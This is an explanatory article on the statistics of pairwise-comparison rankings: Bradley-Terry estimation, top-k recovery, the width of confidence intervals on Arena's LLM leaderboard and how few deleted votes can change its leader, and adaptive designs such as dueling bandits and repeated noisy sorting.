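| One reference system, 500 against each of the others | Reference and another | 15.5 |
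| Same | Two of the others | 22 |
| Chain, 500 between each system and the next | Two neighbours | 15.5 |
| Same | First and last | 47 |

Comparing every system with a single reference is convenient, but compared with a round robin, it doubles the variance of the estimated difference between any two of the other systems, so the same precision takes twice as many comparisons. A chain, which compares each system only with the next, is as precise as a round robin for neighbours, but arranging it in the true order requires already knowing that order.

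A design can work well without including every pair. Chen studied systems arranged in a line, each compared only with those up to r places away. Once r reaches about the square root of K, judging two distant systems is nearly as easy as judging two close ones.

Suppose ten systems are spaced 20 points apart, and the chance of getting any part of their order wrong must be at most 5%. Each of the nine neighbouring pairs can then have a 0.56% chance of error, so the 20-point gap must equal 2.54 standard errors. This takes about 390 comparisons for each of the 45 possible pairs, or 17,500 in total. The top pair needs about 8% more, because its lopsided matches against the bottom systems are less informative. Without pooling, when each pair is judged only on its own comparisons, the total would be around 87,000.

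Pooling is still subject to the lower bound of Ren and colleagues. For a given precision, testing every pair separately takes a number of comparisons that grows with the square of K, while a pooled round robin takes 4(K − 1) divided by the desired variance, which grows in proportion to K. If the neighbours are evenly spaced and no match is very lopsided, the round robin's total has the same form as the bound. If one pair is much closer than the rest, the round robin still needs more comparisons than the bound, because it has to measure every pair as precisely as the closest one requires.

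Fitting the scores requires results that connect the whole field. If the field splits into two groups that were never compared with each other, the results don't determine how far apart the two groups' scores should be. If the groups were compared but one won every time, moving their scores further apart always improves the fit, so no finite set of scores fits best. A new system that has won all its comparisons therefore has no finite score yet.

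Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, give an error bound for any fixed design, however uneven, provided that the range of scores is limited and the field is well enough connected. Up to constants, the error in a score difference is at most

√(R ln K) + (ln K)²/λ

where R is the effective resistance between the two systems and λ measures how well the comparisons tie the whole field together. The second term means that a weak link elsewhere can loosen the guarantee even for a pair with plenty of comparisons. Han and colleagues need a further balance condition to show that the error follows a bell curve, which ordinary confidence intervals assume. Earlier experiments found that this can fail in very unbalanced designs.

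### Finding the top k

Someone who wants only the best ten of a hundred systems doesn't need to know which of two similar systems ranks third. The important difference is between the tenth and eleventh systems. A mistake occurs when luck places at least one system from outside the top ten above one that belongs in it, so the chance of a mistake also depends on the size of both groups.

Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, found the exact threshold for large fields under the Bradley-Terry model. If D is the lead at the boundary in natural units, the total number of comparisons must exceed about

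K × V × (√ln k + √ln(K − k))² / D²

V is 4 when all the systems are nearly equal and grows as the range of scores widens. Suppose a hundred systems form two blocks, with every system in the upper block 20 points ahead of every system in the lower one. The threshold is about 140,000 comparisons if the upper block has one system, 400,000 if it has ten, and 470,000 if it has fifty. These cases are demanding because every system in the lower block is only 20 points behind the upper block. In most real fields, many systems are too far behind to be mistaken for one of the top ten.

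Ranking takes fewer comparisons if a few misplaced systems are acceptable. It is then easier to identify most of the top quarter than most of the top five. Many systems rank below the top five, and a handful of them with lucky results can displace most of that group, but only a small fraction of the top quarter.

### Counting wins or fitting a model

The simplest way to pick the top k is to count how many comparisons each system won. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed this method without assuming any model of the win probabilities. They define the true order by Borda score, and Δ now stands for the difference in that score between the systems ranked k and k+1. With 32 K ln K/Δ² comparisons, an error is extremely unlikely. With fewer than about K ln K/(98 Δ²), any method will fail in at least one-seventh of runs in the worst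 case.

The two numbers differ by a factor of about 3,100, so they show how the number of comparisons grows but are little use for planning. Part of the difference comes from the first number's very strict error rate, which is 10⁻²⁸ for a hundred systems. Accepting an error rate of one in 10,000 cuts the first number to a quarter. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) narrows the range further. To recover the full order, every pair of neighbours must meet the same condition as the boundary pair.

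Win counting requires every pair to have the same chance of being compared. Otherwise, a leaderboard that shows new systems more often would give them more wins just for appearing more. Two systems can also have nearly equal Borda scores even when one clearly beats the other directly. If the better system wins every match-up with probability 1/2 + g, two neighbours in the ranking have identical win probabilities against all the others, so their Borda scores differ by only 2g/K. Shah and Wainwright calculate that counting then needs on the order of K³ ln K/g² comparisons, whereas the noisy sorting methods above need K ln K/g².

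Maximum likelihood is the statistical name for the usual Bradley-Terry fit, which accounts for who played whom and so can handle an uneven schedule. The spectral method *Rank Centrality* (2012), by Negahban, Oh and Shah, uses a random walk between systems. Each step picks an opponent of the current system at random and tends to move there if that opponent won most of the comparisons between the two. The walk spends more time at stronger systems, and the long-run share of time at each system estimates the exponential of its Bradley-Terry score.

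*Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2017) proves that the spectral method and maximum likelihood with a penalty on extreme scores both find the exact top k with order K ln K/Δ² comparisons. Here Δ is the difference between the exponentials of the kth and (k+1)th highest scores, divided by the exponential of the highest score. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that pairs are chosen at random, and that the strongest system's advantage over the weakest stays bounded as the field grows. Systems must also be compared with about ln K different opponents on average, because otherwise some would probably have no comparisons.

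Shah and Wainwright tested win counting against Spectral MLE, a hybrid of the two model-based methods, on 500 simulated items. Both found the top 125 when the data followed the Bradley-Terry model. When the data did not follow the model, for instance because two groups of judges had opposite tastes, Spectral MLE often failed and counting did not. Counting also did better on three small sets of human judgments, including the city distances mentioned earlier.

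This is weaker evidence against maximum likelihood than it may seem. In the simulations every pair was compared the same number of times, and in that case ordinary maximum likelihood always ranks systems in the same order as their win counts. The failures therefore came from the hybrid algorithm. Counting and maximum likelihood can produce different orders only when some pairs are compared more often than others, and raw win counts are then unreliable.

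Chen, Gao and Zhang compared the two model-based methods and found that maximum likelihood reaches the best possible constant, while the spectral method generally doesn't. The spectral method's disadvantage grows quickly as the range of scores widens. In their simulations of 200 systems with about 100,000 comparisons, maximum likelihood recovered the top 50 more accurately in every arrangement with a wide range of scores. The methods tied only when the field consisted of two blocks of equal systems, the arrangement Chen, Fan and colleagues used when they found almost no difference.

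## How firmly do the votes on a large public leaderboard fix its order?

Arena's text leaderboard, with its millions of votes, shows how far these formulas go in practice. On 18 November 2026 Arena listed 421 models there, with these six at the top:

| Place | Developer | Score and 95% interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
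| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |

### How votes set the width of an interval

Suppose that a model's opponents are about as strong as it is and that we know their scores exactly. After n votes, the model's share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near an even match, one natural unit of score changes the win probability by a quarter, so the standard error of the score is four times as large, or 2/√n units. Multiplying by 173.7 turns this into 347/√n rating points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives

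± 681/√n

The sample output of *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's leaderboard, follows the same convention. A score with a variance of 10.85 has a standard error of 3.29 and an interval of ±6.46.

The rule fits the top three models well, but it is less accurate for models with very few or very many votes.

| Votes | Interval by the rule | Arena's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 819 | ± 23.8 | ± 21 |
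| 2,157 | ± 14.7 | ± 12 |
| 4,273 | ± 10.4 | ± 10 |
| 12,696 | ± 6.0 | ± 6 |
| 20,779 | ± 4.7 | ± 5 |
| 45,469 | ± 3.2 | ± 4 |
| 84,375 | ± 2.3 | ± 3 |
| 153,897 | ± 1.7 | ± 2 |
| 156,876 | ± 1.7 | ± 4 |
| 194,909 | ± 1.5 | ± 3 |

Ties probably make the intervals in the first two rows narrower than the rule predicts, because they add less noise than wins or losses. If 30% of the votes were ties, the rule would give ±20 for 819 votes and ±12 for 2,157. The effect is small for the leader, perhaps because the votes Arena now collects during ordinary chats never include ties.

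For models with many votes, the intervals are wider than the rule predicts, for at least three reasons. The opponents' scores are also uncertain, and more votes on one model do little to reduce that uncertainty. Lopsided matches carry less information than even ones. Under Arena's reweighting, another vote on a pair that already has many votes adds little.

Of the two models with about 155,000 votes each, one has an interval twice as wide as the other's, which shows how much the choice of opponents can matter. The wider interval belongs to a Meta model from the Llama 3 generation, which probably collected many of its votes against the same few opponents. The model with the most votes, 194,909, has an interval as wide as the rule would give for only about 50,000 votes.

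### Is the leader really ahead?

Dividing the half-widths of the top two models' 95% intervals by 1.96 gives standard errors of 5.1 and 2.6 points. The two errors are nearly independent, so the standard error of the difference is √(5.1² + 2.6²), or 5.7 points. The leader's four-point advantage is only 0.7 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would put one of them at least four points ahead in almost half of all runs.

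If the true lead is four points, each model needs about 118,000 votes for an 80% chance of a significant result. That is nearly 28 times as many as the leader had, and only six of the 421 models had that many. Comparing the two models directly would take about 59,000 votes, a quarter of their combined total, because each vote counts for both models and the result doesn't depend on a third model's strength.

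The true lead may not be 4 points, however, because the votes are compatible with anything from the second model leading by 7 points to the first leading by 15. Confirming a 15-point lead would take about 8,400 votes per model, and confirming a 1-point lead would take 1.9 million. On 22 November, Arena showed its top two models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 7 points apart, well within that range.

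The votes show more clearly which developer is first. Meta's best model is 15 points behind one Google model and 11 behind the other, or about 2.5 and 2.8 standard errors. Meta would be first only if its model were actually better than both.

### When overlapping intervals hide a real difference

Arena calculates the rank spread from the ends of the intervals. The leader's interval starts at 1516, and only two other models have intervals that reach above that, so its worst possible place is third. None of the 421 models has a spread of just one place. The model with 819 votes could be anywhere from 225th to 295th.

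Treating overlapping intervals as a tie, as people often do, is too cautious for a single pair. The leader's interval runs from 1516 to 1536 and that of Meta's model from 1505 to 1517, so they overlap by a point. Yet the scores differ by 15 points, or 2.5 standard errors, and equal models would show a difference at least this large in only about 1.2% of runs. The intervals separate only when the difference exceeds the sum of their half-widths, here 10 + 6 = 16 points. The 95% margin for the difference is smaller, √(10² + 6²) or 11.7 points, because the two errors rarely reach their extremes together.

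The 1.2% applies to a reader who chose this pair before seeing the scores. A reader who compares the leader with all 420 other models, and wants at most a 5% chance of any false claim, needs a difference of about 3.9 standard errors in each comparison. Meta's model is not clearly behind by that standard. Requiring two equally wide intervals not to overlap is the same as requiring a difference of 2.8 standard errors, which is about the threshold after correcting for nine tests.

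Arena treats two models as tied whenever their rank spreads overlap. The Google model in second place therefore ties with the Anthropic model in sixth, because both spreads include third place. Yet their scores differ by 19 points, about six standard errors, and their intervals are far apart. A rank spread shows roughly where a model stands, but testing the difference between two models' scores is a better way to choose between them.

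### What would it cost to fix the whole order?

The scores ran from 1526 down to 953, so the 420 gaps between neighbours averaged 1.4 points. If the models were evenly spaced and received equal numbers of votes, keeping the chance of any mistake in the order to 5% would take about 1.75 million votes per model. Since each comparison counts for two models, the total would be about 370 million comparisons, forty times the 9.2 million votes that Arena had four days later. Lopsided matches would raise the number.

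Real scores are unevenly spaced. In 20 of the 49 pairs of neighbours in the top fifty, both systems had the same score after rounding. Confirming a gap of a tenth of a point takes some 95 million direct comparisons. If 421 scores were scattered at random over this range, the closest two would typically be a few thousandths of a point apart, and confirming that gap would take around 90 billion comparisons.

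A ranking that may reverse models less than ten points apart needs far fewer comparisons. If the models were evenly spaced and had equal vote counts, about six million comparisons would put every pair at least ten points apart in the right order in 95% of runs. Arena has more votes than that, but it has spread them unevenly, and the newest models, which readers care about most, tend to have the fewest.

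### How many votes hold up first place?

Another way to test an order is to ask how few votes one could delete to change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for several sets of comparisons in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*. Deleting every group of votes in turn would take far too long, so they estimated how much deleting each vote would change the difference between two models' scores.

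A vote's influence depends on how surprising it is. For a model with n votes against opponents of similar strength, deleting one vote moves its score by roughly

695 × (result − predicted win probability) / n

points, where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Deleting a win lowers the score and deleting a loss raises it. If a model had a 90% chance of winning, an unexpected loss has nine times the influence of a win.

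Huang and colleagues sorted the votes by influence, deleted those that most favoured the higher-ranked model, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check whether the order had changed. To test a top ten, they repeated this for pairs with one model inside the group and one outside, starting with the closest pair. The table gives the number of deletions that changed which model ranked first.

| Data | Judges | Comparisons | Deletions | Share of the data |
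|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Each number is an upper limit on the deletions needed. The refit confirms that these deletions are enough, but the method can miss a smaller group of votes that have little influence separately and a lot together. Neither human nor AI judges gave consistently firmer rankings. In the human votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting a single vote was enough to change which models were in the top ten, and the same was true of the top twenty. The problem also occurs outside AI. Deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed which NBA team ranked first.

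In the two votes in the first row, one preview version of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Removing those votes made it swap places with another GPT-4 preview. One prompt was about how to make Python classes that others could install, and the other was a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to inspect the answers, and its verdict differed from the voter's both times.

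### Does this show more than a small lead?

First place on Chatbot Arena was fragile almost entirely because the lead was tiny. In 100 separate runs, Huang and colleagues also deleted 1% of the votes at random, and the leader kept its place in 77% of them. Deleting that many votes at random typically moves the difference between two scores by a tenth of its standard error, so the leader must have been only about 0.07 standard errors ahead. When they deleted 0.1% at random, the leader kept its place in 97% of runs, which implies nearly the same lead. The two previews were in effect tied, as an ordinary test of the difference would have shown.

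Huang and colleagues tested a larger lead by removing every comparison involving the runner-up. Changing the leader then required deleting 38 votes, or 63 once they had also removed the models in third to fifth place. They still call the leaderboard "remarkably sensitive", since 63 votes are only 0.1% of the data.

That percentage makes the result look more alarming than it is, because most of the votes don't involve the leader. Suppose two models have 5,000 votes each and one leads by 13.6 points, just enough to be significant. Deleting about 200 of the leader's wins over equally strong opponents would erase the lead. Those wins are 4% of the leader's votes but only 0.35% of a pool of 57,477 votes. Huang and colleagues count a ranking as robust if deleting 1% of all the data cannot change it, so a lead that passes the usual significance test can easily fail theirs.

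The same problem affects the comparison with MT-bench, the only language-model benchmark in the study that passed. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions made it more robust. But MT-bench has only six models, so a much larger share of its votes involves the top two, and its leader may have been further ahead. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

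Huang and colleagues also checked whether a few votes can still change the ranking when ties are based on Arena's confidence intervals. Deleting 29 votes on Chatbot Arena, or 160 on WebDev Arena, changed which models tied for first. This is weak evidence of instability, because any cutoff will have some models close to it, and a few votes can move one across.

The study is more informative about votes that are systematically missing or wrong. Confidence intervals don't account for this bias, which could arise if Arena's filter for repeated prompts removed one kind of vote more than another. The most influential votes also look the most like mistakes. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told The Decoder that these voters may have mis-clicked or not paid attention (*Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*). Inspecting these votes is sensible, but deleting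 them because an AI judge disagrees would replace the voters' preferences with the judge's. Somebody could also add misleading votes on purpose, which is a separate problem.

### Do uneven vote counts favour new models?

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ranking Unraveled* that the Bradley-Terry model can rank a new system too high when the system has had few comparisons and won most of them. They tested four ranking methods on 244,978 Arena comparisons between 57 models, each of which had between 954 and 30,416 comparisons. They also used a smaller dataset of 11 models with 501 to 529 comparisons each.

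Besides Bradley-Terry, they tested the Elo updating rule from chess, a random walk between models, and Glicko, which is similar to Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. In one test, they took every case where model A won most of its comparisons with B, and B won most of its comparisons with C, and checked whether the ranking kept that order. In another, they fitted each method to three-quarters of the data and used it to predict wins in the rest, with 1 as a perfect score.

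| Method | Orders kept, uneven data | Prediction, uneven data | Prediction, even data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Random walk | 51% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets. Although Elo predicts well, they advise against it because its ranking changes with its settings and the order of the votes. In Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, Jason Mars, one of the researchers, warned against trusting a new system's early wins: "You need many, many games to know what the truth is."

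The advice about early wins is sound, but the study's evidence against Bradley-Terry is weak. Its main example of an overrated model is GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, so it had plenty of votes. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit also makes each model's predicted total wins equal its actual total. If the fit overestimated GPT-4 Turbo on a random quarter of the same data, the treatment of ties or a poor fit to particular pairs is a more likely cause than a lack of votes.

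With few votes, a model's score can easily be too high or too low. The score of the model in first place is somewhat more likely to be too high, since luck may have helped it get there. One can correct for this by pulling each score towards the average of all models, more strongly when the score is less certain. For Arena's leader in November 2026, this would subtract well under one point. If the same score were based on only 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, it would still fall by less than two points.

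The larger problem with uneven vote counts is that the least certain scores are often at the top. Reweighting the existing votes can't make up for missing ones, so Arena reserves the right to show new and leading models more often. This means a larger share of the votes involves models whose ranks are still uncertain.

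## How can earlier results guide the choice of the next pair?

A round robin compares two poor systems as often as the two closest to first place. Arena instead shows new and leading models more often. An adaptive design goes further and uses the results so far to choose each new pair. This can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed or not reduce it at all, depending on how the systems are spaced in quality and what the comparisons are for.

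### The dueling-bandit problem

In the classic bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine, a gambler with several machines must divide the plays between testing all of them and using the one that has paid best so far. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) adapted this to situations where nobody can measure a payout. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two of K options at a time, possibly the same option twice, and sees only which one won.

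Their example is a company that installs a search engine with K built-in ways of ordering results. The engine mixes the results of two methods into one list, and the employees' clicks show which method they prefer. Every search with a poor method wastes somebody's time, so some comparisons cost more than others. Yue and colleagues call this cost regret. If Δᵢ is the best system's gap over system i, then

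regret of comparing i with j = Δᵢ + Δⱼ

and the learner tries to keep the total low. Suppose the leader of a field is 5 rating points ahead of one rival and 100 points ahead of everyone else. Comparing the leader with that rival costs 0.007, while comparing two of the others costs 0.28, or 39 times as much. Only comparing the leader with itself costs nothing.

The interleaved filter algorithm picks a random system as its candidate and compares it in turn with every other remaining system. It drops a system once the comparisons show with high confidence that the candidate is better. If another system proves better than the candidate, it becomes the new candidate, and the algorithm also drops every system that was trailing the old one. With K systems and T comparisons, the expected regret grows in proportion to (K/Δ) ln T, where Δ is the gap between the best two systems. No algorithm can improve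 on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The proof needs two assumptions about any three systems A, B and C, ranked in that order. The first, strong stochastic transitivity, is that A's gap over C is at least as large as the larger of A's gap over B and B's gap over C. The second, the stochastic triangle inequality, is that A's gap over C is no larger than the sum of those two gaps. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both.

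### Low regret or a reliable winner

People who run leaderboards usually want to name the best system at a stated error rate, which is a different goal from low regret. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) distinguishes the two by how they weight comparisons. Regret depends on which systems are compared, whereas a count of comparisons weights every pair equally.

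Yue and colleagues point out that a tournament can find the best system with close to the fewest comparisons possible in the worst case and still accumulate very high regret. Suppose three poor, nearly equal systems meet in an early round. Deciding which is best takes a great many comparisons, and each one adds the full regret of showing two poor systems.

An algorithm with low regret ends up comparing the apparent leader with itself. That suits the search engine, which can then serve everyone the best results, but it adds no evidence about which system is best. A public site has some reason to care about regret, because visitors who keep getting two bad answers may leave, but it still needs comparisons between different systems to support its ranking.

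A learner can turn a method for finding the best system into a low-regret method by running it with an error rate of 1/T and then using the winner for the rest of the T comparisons. A wrong choice adds at most T to the regret and happens with probability 1/T, so it raises the expected regret by at most 1. But a low-regret algorithm doesn't automatically provide an error rate for the system it favours.

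### Relative upper confidence bounds

Interleaved filter has to know T in advance, and real preferences often violate its assumptions. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, removed the need for T and assumed only that the field has a Condorcet winner. Their algorithm gives each system the benefit of the doubt. After t comparisons in total, n of them between i and j, the upper bound on i's chance of beating j is

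u(i, j) = i's share of wins against j + √(α ln t / n)

where a larger α makes the algorithm more cautious. Each round then has three steps:

1. Find the systems whose upper bound is at least one half against every opponent. Any of them might still be the Condorcet winner. Pick one at random as the champion.
2. Choose as challenger the system with the highest upper bound against this champion. The champion's bound against itself is exactly one half, so it meets itself only when no other system has a higher bound.
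3. Compare the two and update the record.

If α = 0.51 and 1,000 of the first 10,000 comparisons were between A and B, the square root adds 6.9 percentage points to each system's win rate. If A has won 55% of the 1,000, B's upper bound is 51.9%, which is above 50%, so B can still be champion. If A has won 60%, B's upper bound is only 46.9%, which rules B out for now. B could become a candidate again later, because ln t keeps growing and slowly raises the bounds of pairs that are no longer compared.

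Zoghi and colleagues proved that the regret grows only with ln t, and that the bound holds at every t. With probability 1 − δ, two systems that are not the winner meet at most about ln t/Δ² times, up to a constant, where Δ is the smaller of the winner's gaps over them. This limit applies only after an initial period of

[ (4α − 1)K² / ((2α − 1)δ) ]^(1/(2α − 1))

comparisons. For ten systems and an error rate of 5%, that is 6,000 comparisons if α is 1. But the experiments used α = 0.51, which makes it 104,000 to the fiftieth power. The algorithm's good results therefore can't be credited to this guarantee.

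In simulated searches with 16, 32 and 64 ranking methods, the algorithm accumulated five to ten times less regret than the best earlier method and reached higher accuracy with about a fifth as many comparisons. When stopped, the algorithm returns the system that has beaten the most others, but it doesn't state an error rate. A leaderboard's operators could supply one by running an e-process on the pairs the algorithm picks.

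### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, replaces the optimistic bound with a random draw. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, draws one value from each, and acts as if those values were true. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) does this twice per comparison, once to choose each system.

If A has beaten B w times and lost l times, A's win probability follows a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and l + 1. After 11 wins and 2 losses, this distribution has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10. After 1,100 wins and 200 losses, the standard deviation is only 0.01, so values drawn from this distribution hardly vary.

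To choose the first system, the algorithm draws a win probability for every pair and takes the system that beats the most others in that draw. It then makes fresh draws for that system's pairs and picks the opponent with the highest drawn chance of beating it. Systems with few comparisons are chosen now and then because their draws vary widely, but a system that has lost many times is almost never chosen.

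Wu and Liu add upper and lower confidence bounds to keep the algorithm from repeatedly choosing a system that isn't the best. For example, system 1 could beat every other system 50.1% of the time, while system 2 loses narrowly to system 1 but always beats the rest. System 1 is the Condorcet winner, but in most random draws it loses to about half of its opponents, while system 2 appears to beat nearly all of its own. The algorithm could therefore keep choosing system 2 for a long time. The upper bounds prevent this because enough comparisons between the two rule system 2 out. When choosing the opponent, the algorithm also skips any system already shown to be better than the first choice, since another win would add little information. The upper bounds seldom excluded any system in Wu and Liu's experiments.

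Without ties, the regret over T comparisons of K systems is at most of order K² ln T. If there is also a Condorcet winner and certain win probabilities are not equal, the bound is of order K ln T + K² ln ln T. When T is a million, ln ln T is only 2.6. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) notes that the quadratic growth may be acceptable when K is small. But going from 10 systems to 400 multiplies K² by 1,600.

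A Bradley-Terry model can reduce the number of distributions a method has to track. *DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapted form of double Thompson sampling to search for a language model's best answer to a question, with the same model as judge. It keeps one distribution per answer instead of one per pair, so ten answers need 10 distributions instead of 45, and a comparison between two answers helps to place both against all the others. It also drops any answer whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound. The method reached 94% accuracy on a set of mathematics questions, 20 percentage points more than the strongest alternative. But it also writes new answers during the search, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of choosing pairs well.

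### What low-regret data can prove

In *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021) tested whether data from double Thompson sampling also support ordinary significance tests. They ran 5,000 simulations for each condition, with three or five options, and compared the algorithm with random pairing. The algorithm had much lower regret and included the best option in almost every comparison. But random pairing needed fewer comparisons to reach 80% power, and the algorithm produced more false positives when all options were equal.

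The loss of power is less damaging than it seems, because Saxena and colleagues averaged it over all pairs, including pairs of poor options that the algorithm avoids on purpose. Their result shows that low-regret data are a bad basis for ranking all the options, but it is weak evidence about whether the data identify the winner.

The false positives are a problem for any adaptive design. Suppose two equal systems meet once, and meet again only if A won. A's share of wins is 0% in half of all runs, 50% in a quarter and 100% in a quarter, which averages 37.5% instead of 50%. If A loses the first comparison, no later ones dilute that loss. Saxena and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which, unlike an e-process, assumes that the number of comparisons doesn't depend on the results.

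### Sorting systems into groups by average win rate

A leaderboard may need to show the top ten or the whole order as well as the winner. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) treats these as one problem, which is to sort the systems into ranked groups whose sizes the user chooses. The groups have 10 and 90 members for a top ten out of a hundred, and one member each for a full order. The true order is defined by Borda score, so a system can rank above another that usually beats it in direct comparisons.

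In each round, the algorithm compares every system it has not yet placed with a random opponent from the whole field, including systems already placed. The system's share of wins in these comparisons estimates its Borda score, and the confidence interval around the estimate narrows with each round. For a top ten, the algorithm admits a system once its share is clearly above that of the eleventh, and rejects one once its share is clearly below that of the tenth. It stops once it has placed every system.

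Write τᵢ for the Borda score of the system ranked i. Finding the top k then takes a number of comparisons of the order of

Σ (i ≤ k) 1/(τᵢ − τₖ₊₁)² + Σ (i > k) 1/(τₖ − τᵢ)²

up to logarithmic factors. A fixed design that counts wins needs about K ln K/(τₖ − τₖ₊₁)², as Shah and Wainwright showed, because it measures every system as precisely as the two at the boundary. In the adaptive design, a system far from the boundary drops out early.

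Suppose a hundred systems have evenly spaced Borda scores and the aim is to find the top ten. In units of one over the squared spacing, the adaptive sum is 3.2 and the corresponding figure for the fixed design is 100, so the adaptive design uses about a thirtieth as many comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. This advantage disappears if the systems instead form two blocks with equal scores within each block, because every system is then equally far from the boundary. It also disappears if the aim is to rank all the evenly spaced systems, because each is equally close to its nearest neighbour.

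The formula leaves out constant factors, which are large in the proof. Heckel and colleagues found their theoretical intervals much wider than necessary and used narrower ones in most of their simulations.

### How much does the Bradley-Terry model save?

Heckel and colleagues' algorithm assumes no model of the win probabilities. They proved that, under certain conditions, assuming the Bradley-Terry model when it holds can reduce the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

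The proof compares two numbers. Let S be the sum of inverse squared gaps for the chosen groups. Any method that is reliable on all the Bradley-Terry fields in question needs on average at least

c × ln(1/(2δ)) × S

comparisons, where δ is the error rate. The model-free algorithm needs at most another constant times ln(K/δ) × S, with an additional double logarithm of the gaps. For ten systems, an error rate of 5% and a smallest gap of 0.75 percentage points, the logarithms in the two expressions differ by a factor of about 5.5.

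This is consistent with the earlier finding that a Bradley-Terry fit can cut the number of comparisons needed for a round robin of ten systems to a fifth, because that saving was relative to judging each pair only on its own results. A Borda score already combines a system's results against all its opponents, so it gets much of the benefit of pooling without fitting a model.

The main condition is that no win probability comes too close to 0 or 1. The constant c shrinks as more lopsided comparisons are allowed. It is 0.164 if win probabilities stay between 3/8 and 5/8 (leads of up to 89 rating points) and 0.07 if they stay between 1/4 and 3/4 (up to 191 points). The same formula gives about 0.0003 for the 573 points between the first and last models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. With a constant this small, the theorem doesn't rule out a much larger saving, so it applies better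 to a group of close competitors than to the whole of Arena.

In the extreme case where the stronger system always wins, the model-free algorithm needs on the order of K² ln K comparisons to find the best of K systems, because comparisons with random opponents barely distinguish systems close in rank. Methods based on sorting need only on the order of K ln K.

Heckel and colleagues also simulated sets of ten systems, comparing their algorithm with two that rely on a model or on transitivity. Theirs needed fewer comparisons when the win probabilities were moderate, and more when the stronger system in the most lopsided pair was almost certain to win. They then replaced some of the Bradley-Terry win probabilities with random numbers. Their algorithm still found the top system at the promised error rate, while the failure rates of the other two became very large. The other two were designed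 for systems that fit their assumptions, so this test doesn't show that they fail where those assumptions hold. But someone who can't check the model loses little by using an algorithm that doesn't need it, as long as the systems are closely matched.

### Sorting with unreliable comparisons

Ordinary sorting algorithms are adaptive too. In *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) studied how Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, behaves when some results are wrong. Quicksort picks a random system as a pivot, compares every other system with it once, and separates those that beat the pivot from those that lost to it. It then repeats this within each group. Even with wrong results, it always finishes, never repeats a pair, and uses on the order of K ln K comparisons to rank K systems.

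A single pass of Quicksort does not reliably order two systems of similar strength. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that it places A above B equals A's probability of beating B, whether or not it compares the two directly. If A is 5 Elo points stronger, one pass orders the pair correctly only 50.7% of the time.

Maystre and Grossglauser proved that repeating the sort and combining the orders by majority places nearly all systems correctly, with the misplaced fraction approaching zero as K grows. This takes on the order of λ² K ln⁶ K comparisons, where λ is 173.7 divided by the average spacing in rating points. With many systems, this is far fewer than the roughly K² comparisons that random pairs need. However, λ² is about 1,200 when the spacing averages 5 points, so the result is little help in planning a comparison of closely matched systems.

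A recommended method for practical use is to sort the items repeatedly and collect all the individual comparisons. On three datasets, this did as well as much more complicated ways of choosing pairs, and clearly better than choosing pairs at random. It needs almost no computing and has no settings to adjust.

Ranking takes fewer comparisons if the result of each one is kept, rather than only the finished order from each sort. To rank ten systems spaced 5 points apart with at most a 5% chance of any mistake in the order, a majority vote among complete orders would need about 31,000 sorts of some 20 comparisons each, or 640,000 comparisons in total. A Bradley-Terry fit to the individual comparisons would need fewer than half as many, because it also uses indirect evidence that the finished orders leave out.

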